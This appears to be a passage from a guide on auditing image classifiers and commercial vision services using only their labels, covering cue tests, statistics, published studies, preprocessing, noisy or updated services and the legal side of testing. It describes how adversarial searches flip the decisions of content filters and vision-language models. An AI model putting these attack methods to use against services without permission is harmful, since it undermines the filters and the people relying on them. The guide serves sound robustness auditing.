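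Steps 2 and 3 take only eight queries per picture for four listed differences. Making the edits takes most of the work, since every version also needs a label check. She can cut out the shark and paste it onto a beach, but pasting leaves an edge around the animal, so the comparison picture should show the same cut-out shark pasted back onto a sea.

The best control changes about as many pixels as the edit that removes the suspected cue, but leaves the cue in place. For the shark, she could replace the sea with a different sea. If that flips the decision as often as replacing it with sand does, the classifier is reacting to new backgrounds in general and not to the absence of water.

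With hard labels, the auditor won't notice if the sand makes "shark" less probable without changing the label. She can recover some of this information by running a pixel search on both versions. If the smallest perturbation she finds shrinks from 4 to 1, the sand has probably moved the picture towards the decision boundary. But this takes thousands of queries, and the difference has to be larger than the variation between repeated searches.

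### Sufficiency and necessity

Step 2 tests whether a change is sufficient, meaning that it flips the decision by itself. Step 3 tests whether the change is necessary, meaning that undoing it while keeping the rest of the edit restores the original decision. Both results apply only to that picture and that edit.

Either step, or both, can fail when cues interact. The table shows what the auditor would find under four possible rules when an edit changes the background, colour and texture.

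| The decision flips if the edit changes | Sufficient alone | Necessary |
|---|---|---|
| the background | background | background |
| the background and the colour | none | background and colour |
| the background or the colour | background, colour | none |
| any two of the three | none | none |

Suppose the classifier's decision flips when any two of three changes are present. No single change flips it, and undoing one change from the full edit leaves it flipped, so testing the changes one at a time would suggest that none of them matters. To find the rule, the auditor has to test combinations. Three changes give eight combinations, including the original and the full edit, but ten give 1,024. With a long list, she can test all the pairs, though she may miss rules that involve three or more changes.

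The terms "necessary" and "sufficient" also apply to the features themselves, but in reverse. If removing the water is sufficient to flip the decision, then the water was necessary for the label "shark", which makes it a decision-critical cue. A feature is sufficient for a label if the classifier gives that label when the rest of the picture is removed.

A classifier might label a picture "shark" if it contains either a fin or water. Removing the water from a picture with a visible fin would then leave the label unchanged, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores water. She can check by submitting a picture of empty sea. If the classifier labels it "shark", water is sufficient for the label even though it wasn't necessary in her original picture.

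### Counting over many pictures

To find out how much a cue matters in general, the auditor needs many pairs of pictures that differ only in that cue. For example, she might use 200 pairs, each showing the same animal on its usual background and on an unusual one.

| | Right on unusual background | Wrong on unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on usual background** | 130 | 38 |
| **Wrong on usual background** | 6 | 26 |

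Accuracy falls from 84% (168 of 200) to 68% (136 of 200), a net loss of (38 − 6)/200, or 16 percentage points.

McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether a loss like this could be chance. It uses only the 44 pairs in which the two answers differ in correctness. If the background had no systematic effect, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, so she would expect about 22 losses and 22 gains. The statistic is

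(38 − 6)²/(38 + 6) = 1,024/44 ≈ 23.3.

Values above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. A split as uneven as 38 to 6 would occur about once in a million. The 95% confidence interval for the net loss runs from about 10 to 22 points.

For this test, she has to keep the pictures that the classifier gets wrong on the usual background, although she would drop them before a search for flips. Without them, she would miss the six gains and report a loss of 38 out of 168, or 23 points.

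The statistic can be near zero even if the classifier uses the background. With 22 losses and 22 gains, it would be exactly zero, even though the background decided whether the answer was right in 22% of pairs. She should therefore report the losses and gains separately as well as their difference.

She also needs the control edits, which replace one usual background with another, because McNemar's test can't show that the unusual background caused the loss. If the control edits produce 12 losses and 8 gains, editing alone accounts for about 2 of the 16 points. The pairs must also be independent. Twenty animals on ten backgrounds each would make 200 pairs but provide much less evidence than 200 different animals.

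### Texture, shape and background in photographs

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018) tested whether classifiers rely on shape or texture when the two disagree. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of ResNet-50's. After the researchers trained ResNet-50 on pictures repainted in random styles, its share rose to about 81%. An auditor can calculate this share from hard labels.

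Later studies found that the preference for texture depends heavily on training. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) found that randomly cropping the training pictures increased it, while adding blur, noise and colour distortion reduced it. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues, 2023) reported that a much larger network chose the shape 87% of the time.

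Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) disputed the original conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They argued that conflicting cues force a choice, which measures a network's preference rather than how much it relies on each cue. When they suppressed one kind of information at a time, the networks relied mainly on local shape. Their objection seems right for an audit, because a classifier that calls the cat an elephant may still recognise an ordinary cat whose fur is blurred. The auditor should test this directly.

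Studies of backgrounds show how much the choice of edit matters. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks could often guess the category from the background alone. Backgrounds chosen to cause errors fooled a network on up to 87.5% of pictures whose objects it could otherwise recognise. That figure is based on the worst background found for each object, so it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary change of background causes an error. More accurate networks tended to depend less on backgrounds.

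Newer training methods haven't eliminated the problem. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested CLIP models, which learn from pictures paired with text, and found that they did worse on animals photographed against less common backgrounds. However, the test compared different photographs, which may also differ in pose, lighting or distance, so it isolates the background's effect less well than changing only the background would.

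### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no reliable connection to the task. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied a case where shortcuts were especially likely, because developers had trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another. Anything that distinguished the sources therefore also predicted the disease.

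They trained their own network in the same way, with 408 positive X-rays collected from publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from a single US hospital. It performed well on new X-rays from these sources but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Simpler networks lost as much. The loss remained when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so a difference in how the sources defined a positive case didn't explain it.

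To find candidate shortcuts, they used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect the output, and a GAN that made negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. Both methods identified the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, whose style differed between data sources. They then swapped these markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The classifier's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative X-ray, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one.

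As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the p-value as (r + 1)/(n + 1), where n is the number of random swaps and r is the number with a larger effect than the marker swap. The reported p-values imply that r was 4 for the negative X-ray and 0 for the positive one. The random patches matched the markers in size but probably not in contrast, so swapping a bright letter might have had more effect than swapping a patch of lung, whatever the letter's style. But the two marker swaps moved the output in opposite directions, as expected if the network had learned which style went with which source.

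This test used log odds, and the saliency maps used gradients. With only hard labels, the auditor has neither and would instead define r as the number of random swaps that flip the label. If the marker swap flips the label and 4 of 1,000 random swaps do too, the p-value is again 0.005. But 1,000 controls per picture require many queries, and the test would miss a marker that shifts the log odds without flipping the label.

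DeGrave and colleagues also warn that testing on another hospital's X-rays may not reveal every shortcut. For example, a network can learn to recognise a patient's sex or position, which may predict COVID-19 at both hospitals. Other shortcuts have no particular location in the picture. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, showed that the contrast and sharpness of a chest X-ray, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can act as shortcuts. Swapping patches wouldn't isolate these, so an auditor would have to adjust contrast or sharpness across the whole picture.

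### Skin images and the judgement of dermatologists

Specialists can look for cues in generated images when nobody knows which cues to suspect. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lesions, two of them smartphone apps. They trained ten generative models, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. Each model made two versions of a photograph, one that its classifier rated as more benign and one that it rated as more malignant.

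Two dermatologists independently examined thousands of these pairs in random order, without knowing which version was which, and recorded every feature that differed. Darker pigmentation was the most common difference for all five classifiers, and dermatologists also treat it as a sign of melanoma. But the classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) adds the amount of hair on the surrounding skin to these doubtful cues.

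The dermatologists did a very careful version of step 1 of the five-step test. A pair could differ in several features, and the researchers used how often each feature differed as a rough estimate of how much it affected the classifier. They acknowledge that this frequency also depends on how common the feature is in the photographs, what the generator tends to change and what dermatologists notice. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) raises a similar concern that it can be hard to tell whether a generated image reflects the classifier, the generator or the optimisation method.

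A hard-label auditor can't copy the method directly, because the generative models have to learn from the classifier itself. But she can still ask specialists to list the differences between the two images in each pair that a hard-label search produces.

### Checking the test on classifiers with known cues

In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) asked whether tests of this kind find the right cue. They trained a diffusion model with seven settings, each meant to control one feature that doctors use to assess skin lesions. For each test, they raised one setting from 0 to 1 and left the other six and the starting noise unchanged.

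The settings also changed features they weren't meant to change. Raising the pigmentation setting increased measured pigmentation by an average of 3.2 standard deviations, but it increased the blue-whitish veil, a hazy layer over the lesion, by 7.2. An auditor who assumed that the setting changed only pigmentation could mistake the veil's effect for an effect of pigmentation. Rahman and colleagues' later analysis suggests that the veil accounted for only a small part of the classifiers' response, but most of the variation remained unexplained.

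The researchers checked the audit on control classifiers they had trained to detect one known feature. The control for the veil failed at first because almost no lesions had one. The pictures with high and low veil scores differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in the veil score but by 1.22 in the blood vessel score, so the control had probably learned to detect vessels. After matching the training pictures on the other six features, the researchers built 16 new controls for four other features, and the audit identified the right feature in every case. Their version of TCAV, a common method that uses a network's internal activations, did so in 11 of 16.

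They also trained 18 classifiers on randomly shuffled melanoma labels, which should have taught them nothing about melanoma. Eleven still responded most to the pigmentation setting, though usually weakly, so an auditor who only ranked the cues would have named pigmentation as the main cue for these too. In all 15 classifiers trained on real labels from the same collection, the pigmentation setting raised the melanoma score. Their average response, relative to each classifier's usual variation, was about four times that of the classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

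Rahman and colleagues measured logits, the scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. An auditor who sees only hard labels could instead count how often the label changes, and use the same kinds of controls. She can train one classifier on pictures where the background predicts the label and another on pictures where it doesn't, then run the test on both. If the test finds that both rely on the background, the test is faulty.

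### Causal pixel sets

An auditor can also look for cues by hiding parts of the image. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) defines a sufficient set as a minimal group of pixels that keeps the original label when everything else is masked, meaning that removing any pixel from the group would lose the label. A necessary set is a minimal group whose masking changes the label while the rest of the image stays visible. A complete set is both sufficient and necessary.

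Finding exact sets is computationally intractable, so they use approximations from ReX, a tool that Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*. ReX divides the picture into parts, masks different combinations of them and records which unmasked parts are enough to keep the label. In *You Only Explain Once* (2023), a part gets a responsibility of 1 if it keeps the label by itself, or 1/5 if the smallest combination that includes it and keeps the label has five parts. ReX then splits the most responsible parts further, ranks the pixels by responsibility and adds them to a masked picture in that order until the original label returns.

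Across three networks and three image datasets, the sufficient sets averaged 2,173 pixels, about 4% of each image. In one photograph of a colobus monkey, masking the pixels around the muzzle changed ResNet-50's prediction to "guenon", another monkey. An auditor could take this as a hint that the network uses the muzzle to tell the two apart.

Adding more of the original picture can also remove the correct label. ResNet-50 labelled a small set of pixels "ladybug", but the label changed to "adolescent newt" when Kelly and Chockler restored a few more pixels (they give the number as 10 in one place and 20 in another). The network labelled the full picture "ladybug" again. An auditor therefore can't assume that a feature sufficient in one setting stays sufficient when other features are present.

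The basic sets need only hard labels, while versions that require a minimum confidence need probabilities. A pixel set shows where the information is, but it doesn't show whether that information is shape, colour or texture, because masking the muzzle removes all three together. Kelly and Chockler's experiments also replace masked pixels with black, which produces images unlike real photographs. Auditors can use pixel sets to choose which realistic edits to test next.

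In *Out-of-the-box*, Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler (2025) use the same sufficient sets to attack object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. In 62.45% of cases, the set for an object extended outside its box, so the detector was using some of the surroundings. Their attack, BlackCAtt, changes only pixels in the set. Within a fixed LPIPS limit, a version that uses only the detector's labels and boxes made the YOLO detector miss the object in 28.4% of pictures, compared with 10.0% for noise around the edge of the box.

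Navaratnarajah and colleagues argue that BlackCAtt is explainable because it changes only causes of the detection. To support this, they would need a control that changes the same number of pixels outside the sufficient set, but their baselines add noise to the whole picture or around the box. A picture can also contain several separate sufficient sets. For example, the fin and the water might each be enough to detect a shark. BlackCAtt attacks only one set, which they suggest could explain some of its failures. Finding the set takes about 2,125 queries per picture, more than many hard-label attacks need to flip a classifier's decision.

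### Searching for cues in words

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) looks for cues using generated pictures instead of starting from photographs. It generates a picture from a text prompt, submits it to the classifier and records the probability of a chosen category. Language models then revise the prompt to raise that probability, for up to 1,000 rounds. The method finally returns words that describe what the classifier associates with the category.

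UNBOX was tested on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds to create a misleading link between background and species. It returned "water" for waterbirds and "branch" for landbirds. This matches the known shortcut, but it doesn't prove that the classifier uses water. The words came from descriptions of generated pictures that the classifier had assigned to the class with high confidence, and image generators often draw ducks on water anyway. The auditor would still need to change the background behind the same bird and see whether the label changes.

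UNBOX needs probabilities, so it would have to be adapted for a hard-label audit. It counts a change in probability of more than 0.0001 as progress, whereas a hard label doesn't change until the category becomes the top prediction. The auditor could generate 100 pictures per prompt and score the prompt by the share that receives the right label. But 1,000 rounds would then take 100,000 queries per category, and early prompts might all score zero, giving the search no direction.

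The table summarises the access each method needs.

| Method | Access used | What a hard-label auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Applying and undoing single changes | hard labels | use it unchanged |
| Pixel sets, Kelly and Chockler | labels; probabilities for some versions | find the basic sets |
| BlackCAtt, Navaratnarajah and colleagues | a detector's labels and boxes; scores for some versions | adapt it to classifiers |
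| Chest X-ray audit, DeGrave and colleagues | gradients and log odds | swap markers and count flips |
| Skin image audit, DeGrave and colleagues | the models themselves | have specialists examine other edits |
| Diffusion settings, Rahman and colleagues | logits | count flips as each setting rises |
| UNBOX, Carnemolla and colleagues | probabilities | estimate a score from many pictures |

### Predictive features that people cannot see

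The cues discussed so far are all ones a person can name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers also use patterns that predict the label but that people can't see. On this view, an adversarial perturbation works by changing such a pattern.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as a function f that turns a picture x into a number. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive when every picture is changed in the worst way within a size limit. Suppose the average is 0.1, but the worst change within the limit lowers y × f(x) by 0.5 for every picture. The average then falls to −0.4, so the feature is useful but not robustly useful.

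*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* tested whether adversarial perturbations contain information that helps classify ordinary pictures. The experiment slightly altered CIFAR-10 training pictures until a network gave each one a chosen wrong label, then relabeled the pictures to match, so a picture that looked like a dog might be labeled "cat". A new network trained only on these pictures classified 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The perturbations must therefore have contained information about real cats and the other classes.

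Visible features might explain part of this result. Because the wrong labels were random, a picture altered to look like a cat to the network might also have gained faint visible cat features. Goh (2019) found evidence of this in *Robust Feature Leakage*. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version that gave each category the label of the next one. In that version, visible dog features would have led the new network to the wrong answer on ordinary dogs, yet it still classified 43.7% of test pictures correctly. Faint visible features don't seem to explain that result.

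*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a single network rather than predictive features. Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled one network but didn't transfer to others, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing useful about ordinary pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that the supposed features were much less useful to networks trained by other methods, such as learning from unlabelled pictures. Invisible predictive features therefore seem to exist, but they may depend on how the network learned.

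An auditor who finds a pixel-level flip usually can't tell which kind it is. Repeating the training experiment on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures with 1,000 queries each would take 50 million queries, or 19 days at 1,800 a minute. It would be easier to test whether the perturbation also fools other networks, which would suggest a shared pattern. But HopSkipJump's perturbations rarely transfer, so a failure to transfer is only weak evidence that there is no shared pattern.

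An auditor who flips a decision with a pixel-level perturbation should report it as a failure at a given distance, not as a cue. To show that the pattern works as a cue, she would have to test it like any other suspected feature. She could add the same perturbation to 200 new pictures, separately add an upside-down copy of it to the same pictures as a control, and compare how many decisions each one flips.

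## Auditing a live service rather than a model

A commercial service processes an uploaded photograph in several steps before passing it to a neural network, then processes the network's output further before returning a label. An auditor's measurements therefore cover the whole pipeline. If she finds a large distance to the decision boundary, the model may be robust, or an earlier step may have erased her changes to the image.

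| Stage | What the service may do | How this can mislead the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | compress the file | small changes vanish |
| Resizing and cropping | shrink the picture and keep only the middle | changes to discarded pixels add distance but do nothing |
| Randomness | crop at random or add noise | the same file gets different labels |
| Model | switch to a new version | the boundary moves in the middle of a search |
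| Threshold | reject only above a certain score | the boundary depends on a setting as well as the model |
| Returned label | merge categories or return a list | a new word may not be a new answer |

The measured distance depends on the service's threshold as well as its model. Suppose an upload filter rejects pictures that score at least 0.80 for "weapon", and a picture scores 0.82. An alteration has to lower the score by just over 0.02 to get the picture accepted. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.60, the score has to fall by more than 0.22. The measured distance grows although the model is the same, and the filter also rejects more pictures that are harmless. This is another reason to report errors on unaltered pictures next to the distances.

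### How hidden preprocessing wastes queries

Preprocessing is everything the service does to a picture before passing it to the model. In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*, Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) put different kinds of preprocessing in front of a ResNet-18 and attacked it with HopSkipJump, comparing searches that ignored the preprocessing with searches that allowed for it. The figures are mean ℓ2 distances in untargeted searches, measured on the uploaded picture.

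| Preprocessing | Search ignores it | Search allows for it |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.6 | – |
| crop from 256 to 224 pixels a side | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| shrink from 1,024 to 224, keeping single pixels | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| shrink from 1,024 to 224, blending neighbours | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| compression by a neural network | 25.1 | 15.8 |

The resizing in the third row keeps about one pixel in 21 and ignores the rest. A search that doesn't account for this spreads its changes over all the pixels, so only about 1/21 of their squared length falls on the pixels that are kept. The total distance should then be about √21 ≈ 4.6 times too large, and 16.5 is about 4.6 times 3.6. An auditor who ignored the resizing would make the classifier look more than four times as robust as it is.

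More queries don't make up for ignoring the preprocessing. In targeted searches with QEBA, the distance levelled off after about 10,000 queries, and it stayed larger when the attacker didn't account for preprocessing than when they did.

Saving a picture as an ordinary image file also wastes queries, because HopSkipJump's test changes are tiny. At a distance of 10, a typical pixel value changes by about 0.0000002, while an ordinary file stores values in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004. If the boundary picture is itself a saved file, all 100 test copies round to that same file, and the auditor learns nothing from them. She has to use much larger test changes than those in the original settings.

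Resizing has a simple remedy. If the service shrinks every picture to 224 by 224, it should leave a picture of that size alone, so the auditor can run her search at that size. She then works out the smallest change to the full-sized photograph that gives the same result after shrinking. Suppose the service averages two neighbouring pixels, 0.40 and 0.60, into 0.50, and the search needs 0.55. The smallest change adds 0.05 to each pixel. In general, if M is the matrix that does the resizing, the full-sized picture is

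x′ = x + M⁺(m′ − m),

where m and m′ are the small pictures before and after the search, and M⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of M, which gives the smallest change that works. Some values may end up outside the allowed range, and the file format rounds all of them, so the usual check of the saved file matters here too.

JPEG compression needs a different approach, because a compressed image can take only certain values. Sitawarin and colleagues compress each image before submitting it, so that the query contains only changes that survive compression.

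According to the paper's abstract, attacks like these work as well as attacks on the model alone. That holds for cropping and the simplest kind of shrinking, but not for compression by a neural network or for a chain of shrinking, cropping and JPEG compression. Against that chain, targeted QEBA reached a mean distance of 153.7 even when it accounted for every step, compared with 19.1 for the model alone. Part of the gap comes from measuring distance on a larger picture, and part may be real protection, since compression removes some kinds of noise.

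### Finding out what the service does to a picture

An auditor with a contract can ask for the preprocessing settings. Otherwise, she can test for them. The method of Sitawarin and colleagues first uses about 40 queries to find two pictures that differ by 1/255 in a single pixel value but get different labels. Both are so close to the decision boundary that almost any change that reaches the model could change one of their labels. The auditor then tests a guess about the preprocessing. For example, if she guesses that the service keeps only the middle of the picture, she alters only the border. If both labels stay the same after several such changes, the guess is probably right.

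Sitawarin and colleagues tested their method for identifying preprocessing on models that the public can query through Hugging Face, using ten models for each kind of preprocessing. It took an average of 52 queries to find the crop, 70 to find the JPEG quality, and 49 to find the resizing method if it was a common one. The average for resizing rose to 632 when the picture size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. The method needs a service that always gives the same answer to the same file, because its test pictures are so delicate that random noise would change their labels anyway.

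Preprocessing can also undo a change of label after the search has ended. *From Attack to Defense* (2024) reports that light smoothing or JPEG filtering returned most adversarial images to their original class, because searches such as the Boundary Attack stop just across the decision boundary. *MissClick* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that locate where to click on a screen, which are not classifiers. JPEG compression or a slight blur cut the success rate of its untargeted attack on one model from 75% to below 21%. The paper notes that this doesn't establish robustness against an attack designed with the preprocessing in mind.

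A face recognition service must find and crop the face before comparing it with others. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) found that altered pictures transferred better to systems with other face detectors when the attack accounted for differences between detectors. An auditor who prepares pictures on her own copy of a model may therefore see them fail on the live service only because it crops faces differently.

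### When the same picture gets different labels

Random noise is a greater problem for binary search than for most other steps. In the two-number example, the label along the x-axis changes from "cat" to "bus" at 3.33, and the first query is at 4. If the service wrongly returns "cat" for that query, the search discards everything from 0 to 4 and ends at 4.00, even if every later label is right. If each label is right 90% of the time, independently, all ten are right in only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of searches.

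The auditor can repeat each query and take the majority. With three answers, the majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.729 + 0.243 = 0.972.

| Answers per step | Majority right | All ten steps right | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 35% | 10 |
| 3 | 97.2% | 75% | 30 |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92% | 50 |
| 7 | 99.7% | 97% | 70 |

The auditor can save queries by stopping as soon as the majority is decided. If she collects up to three answers, the first two agree 82% of the time, so a step takes 2.18 queries on average instead of three.

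The calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the service caches its answer to each file, submitting the file three times gives no more information than submitting it once. Accuracy also falls near the decision boundary, where the label may be nearly random. If each answer is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right only 64.8% of the time. However, the steps closest to the boundary usually come last, when a mistake changes the result only slightly.

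HopSkipJump's direction estimate is less sensitive to wrong labels because it averages many of them. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, the useful part of the average shrinks to 80% of its noise-free size, and the auditor needs about 1/0.8² ≈ 1.6 times as many queries to compensate. At this stage, the extra queries are better used on new random changes than on repeats.

Noise can also produce false successes. Suppose the service randomly mislabels one submission in 1,000. A search that submits up to 1,000 pictures and stops at the first wrong label will report a success 63% of the time, even if no alteration has any effect. The auditor should resubmit the final picture 20 times, without counting the answer that ended the search. If that picture's true chance of a wrong label were 50%, 15 or more of the 20 labels would be wrong only about 2% of the time, so 15 is a reasonable minimum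 for a confirmed flip. She should also submit the original photograph 20 times.

### Silent model updates

Providers can replace the model behind a service without customers knowing how its answers will change. *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) collected about 1.76 million answers from commercial image, speech and text services between 2020 and 2022. Performance changed in more than 60% of the 63 combinations of service and dataset.

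Image tagging changed the most. On COCO, a collection of 123,287 photographs labeled for 80 kinds of object, the Everypixel service's accuracy fell by more than 20% between October 2020 and February 2022, and over 70% of its answers changed. The 70% figure probably overstates the change, because *HAPI* counts an answer as different if a single tag differs. Google's service got slightly worse on one image collection and better on another.

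A service's answers can change even when its accuracy doesn't. Microsoft's service for recognising facial emotions scored 71.7% on one dataset in all three years, but about 3% of its answers changed. Other emotion services hardly changed. These records show that silent updates happened often from 2020 to 2022, but today's rate can't be inferred from them.

An update during an audit can invalidate a search, since a picture that was just across the decision boundary may no longer be. It can also make one attack look better than another if the auditor ran them in different weeks. She should therefore run the photographs and attacks in random order, and submit a fixed set of control pictures at the start, every day and at the end. If an update changes 3% of answers, a set of 100 independent pictures has a 95% chance of revealing at least one change. Adding pictures from close to the boundary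 makes the set more sensitive. On a noisy service, she must first measure how often the control pictures' labels change without an update.

A better solution is for the provider to keep one version available for the whole audit and give it an identifier. The results then apply to that version, and a later test with the control pictures can show whether the service that customers use has changed since the audit.

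### Tests on commercial services

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, a service that labels objects in photographs. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and made it more like a photograph of skiers while keeping "dog" among the labels the service returned. The service labelled the final picture "dog" with a score of 91%, although no pixel value differed from the skiing photograph by more than 0.1. The paper reports only one such picture and doesn't give the number of queries used.

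The attack used the scores that Google returned, so it wasn't a hard-label test. In a separate laboratory test by Ilyas and colleagues, a targeted attack on Inception-v3 took a median of 11,550 queries with all the probabilities and 2.7 million with only the top label. To replace the missing score, they added random noise to a picture 50 times and counted how often the classifier still returned the target label, so each estimate took 50 queries.

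The skiing example also shows why the auditor has to define what counts as an error in advance. Google's top label for the altered picture was wrong, but its list still correctly included "snow" at 84% and "winter" at 67%. A customer who searched an archive for winter scenes would still have found the picture.

Brendel and colleagues had already tested two Clarifai models using only labels. In January 2026, Liu, Zhang and colleagues reported a much broader test in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, attacking four image-labelling services with random photographs from ImageNet. To build its first pattern, their attack, DPAttack, measures how strongly the photograph varies at each spatial frequency, draws random noise with the same proportions and keeps only the signs of the noise. It then flips patches of equal sign, much as RayS flips blocks. ADBA, the attack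 they compared it with, also flips blocks but starts with every sign positive.

The table gives success rates for untargeted attacks, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. DPAttack is the version that adjusts its block size to each image.

| Service | ADBA, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | DPAttack, ℓ∞ up to 0.05 | ADBA, ℓ∞ up to 0.1 | DPAttack, ℓ∞ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
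| Imagga | 83% (105) | 100% (20) | 99% (70) | 100% (16) |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (28) | 100% (19) | 68% (26) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (26) | 75% (20) | 56% (35) | 97% (16) |
| Baidu | 65% (26) | 90% (20) | 80% (27) | 99% (16) |

Google's service took surprisingly few queries to fool compared with a standard research network. Choosing the block size takes about 15 queries on an ordinary model, so DPAttack barely had to search at the larger limit. At the smaller limit, the same version fooled a laboratory ResNet-50 on only 55% of photographs within 50 queries, and needed up to 1,000 to reach 97.5%.

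The services may be that fragile, but if a service has thousands of overlapping labels, a slight change to the image can also move its top label from "tiger cat" to "pet", which isn't an error. An auditor who repeats the test should decide beforehand which labels are acceptable and submit random patterns of the same size as a control. The limits allow changes of about 13 and 25 steps out of 255. If random patterns that large flip the label nearly as often as the attack does, the service is sensitive to noise in general and the attack's search has added little.

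### Services built on vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and usually outputs text. To use one as a classifier, the auditor must supply a question, such as "Is this a cat, a dog or something else? Answer with one word." The question becomes part of the oracle, because rewording it may change the answer for the same picture. She also needs a fixed rule for turning replies into labels, including refusals and replies such as "probably a cat". Many of these models produce partly random output, so she needs the repeated queries described above.

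CLIP models avoid most of these difficulties because they choose the category name that best matches the picture. Liu and colleagues tested a large CLIP model on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects, and gave the attack only the chosen category. At a limit of 0.05, DPAttack succeeded on 39.5% of pictures within 50 queries and on 78.5% within 1,000. The hard-label system was simulated, so no commercial filter or compression affected the result.

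*Attacking hard-label large vision–language models with model-sensitive adversarial patch designs* (2026) presents HardPatch, a hard-label attack on models that answer in text. HardPatch ranks parts of the picture by how sensitive the model is to them. It adds noise to the most sensitive part first, then moves on to others until the answer meets the attack's goal.

An auditor has more information when the service returns scores. *Attacking Medical Vision-Language Models with Query-Based Zero-Order Optimization* describes an attack that uses the scores a medical model gives to possible next words. The attack's changes to an image can look like ordinary preprocessing or encoding artifacts, so an auditor of a medical service should also submit copies she has only re-saved at normal quality, to see whether ordinary file handling alone changes the answer.

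### Costs, account rules and permission

Image labelling cost $15 per 10,000 queries at Google, $10 at Microsoft and $6 at Everypixel in both 2020 and 2022, according to *HAPI*. At Google's price, an audit of 1,000 photographs with 1,000 queries each would have cost $1,500, before any repeats or controls. The 2018 label-only attack's 2.7 million queries for a single picture would have cost about $4,000. Rate limits also prolong an audit, which makes a model update during it more likely.

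Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramer (2023) point out in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that queries a service detects as "bad" trigger additional security filters, and they give throttling and account suspension as possible consequences. An auditor of a filter for violent images can hardly avoid such queries, since she has to submit pictures that the filter is meant to catch. If the provider suspends her account halfway through the audit, the pictures she has finished may not represent the whole sample.

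Paying for queries doesn't give an auditor permission to test the service. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that tests like theirs may technically break standard terms of service that prohibit reverse engineering or automated testing. They argue that a limited breach was necessary to find out how vulnerable real systems are, and consistent with standard practice in security research. They used registered accounts, paid the fees, kept the request rate low and were preparing to notify the companies' security teams.

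These precautions are sensible, and such tests serve the public interest. But the argument is ethical, and a provider that disagrees can still close the account or take legal action. Na and colleagues asked Clarifai for permission first, which is safer. A third-party auditor who can't get permission should take legal advice before sending any queries, because the rules differ between countries and an ethics board can't waive a company's contract.

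A written agreement between the auditor and the provider should name the accounts, dates, request rate and maximum number of queries. It should state which kinds of images the auditor may submit, since photographs of patients or identifiable faces need separate protection. The provider should promise not to suspend the accounts or sue over tests within these limits. The agreement must also settle when the auditor may publish, and the provider shouldn't be able to block unfavourable results.

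### When the provider treats the auditor differently

A provider that knows about an audit can give the auditor a better model than its customers get. It can also distort the results unintentionally. For example, a fraud filter that detects thousands of similar pictures might block them, slow them down or return the same stored label for all of them. In the last case, every search for an adversarial example would fail, and the classifier would seem perfectly robust.

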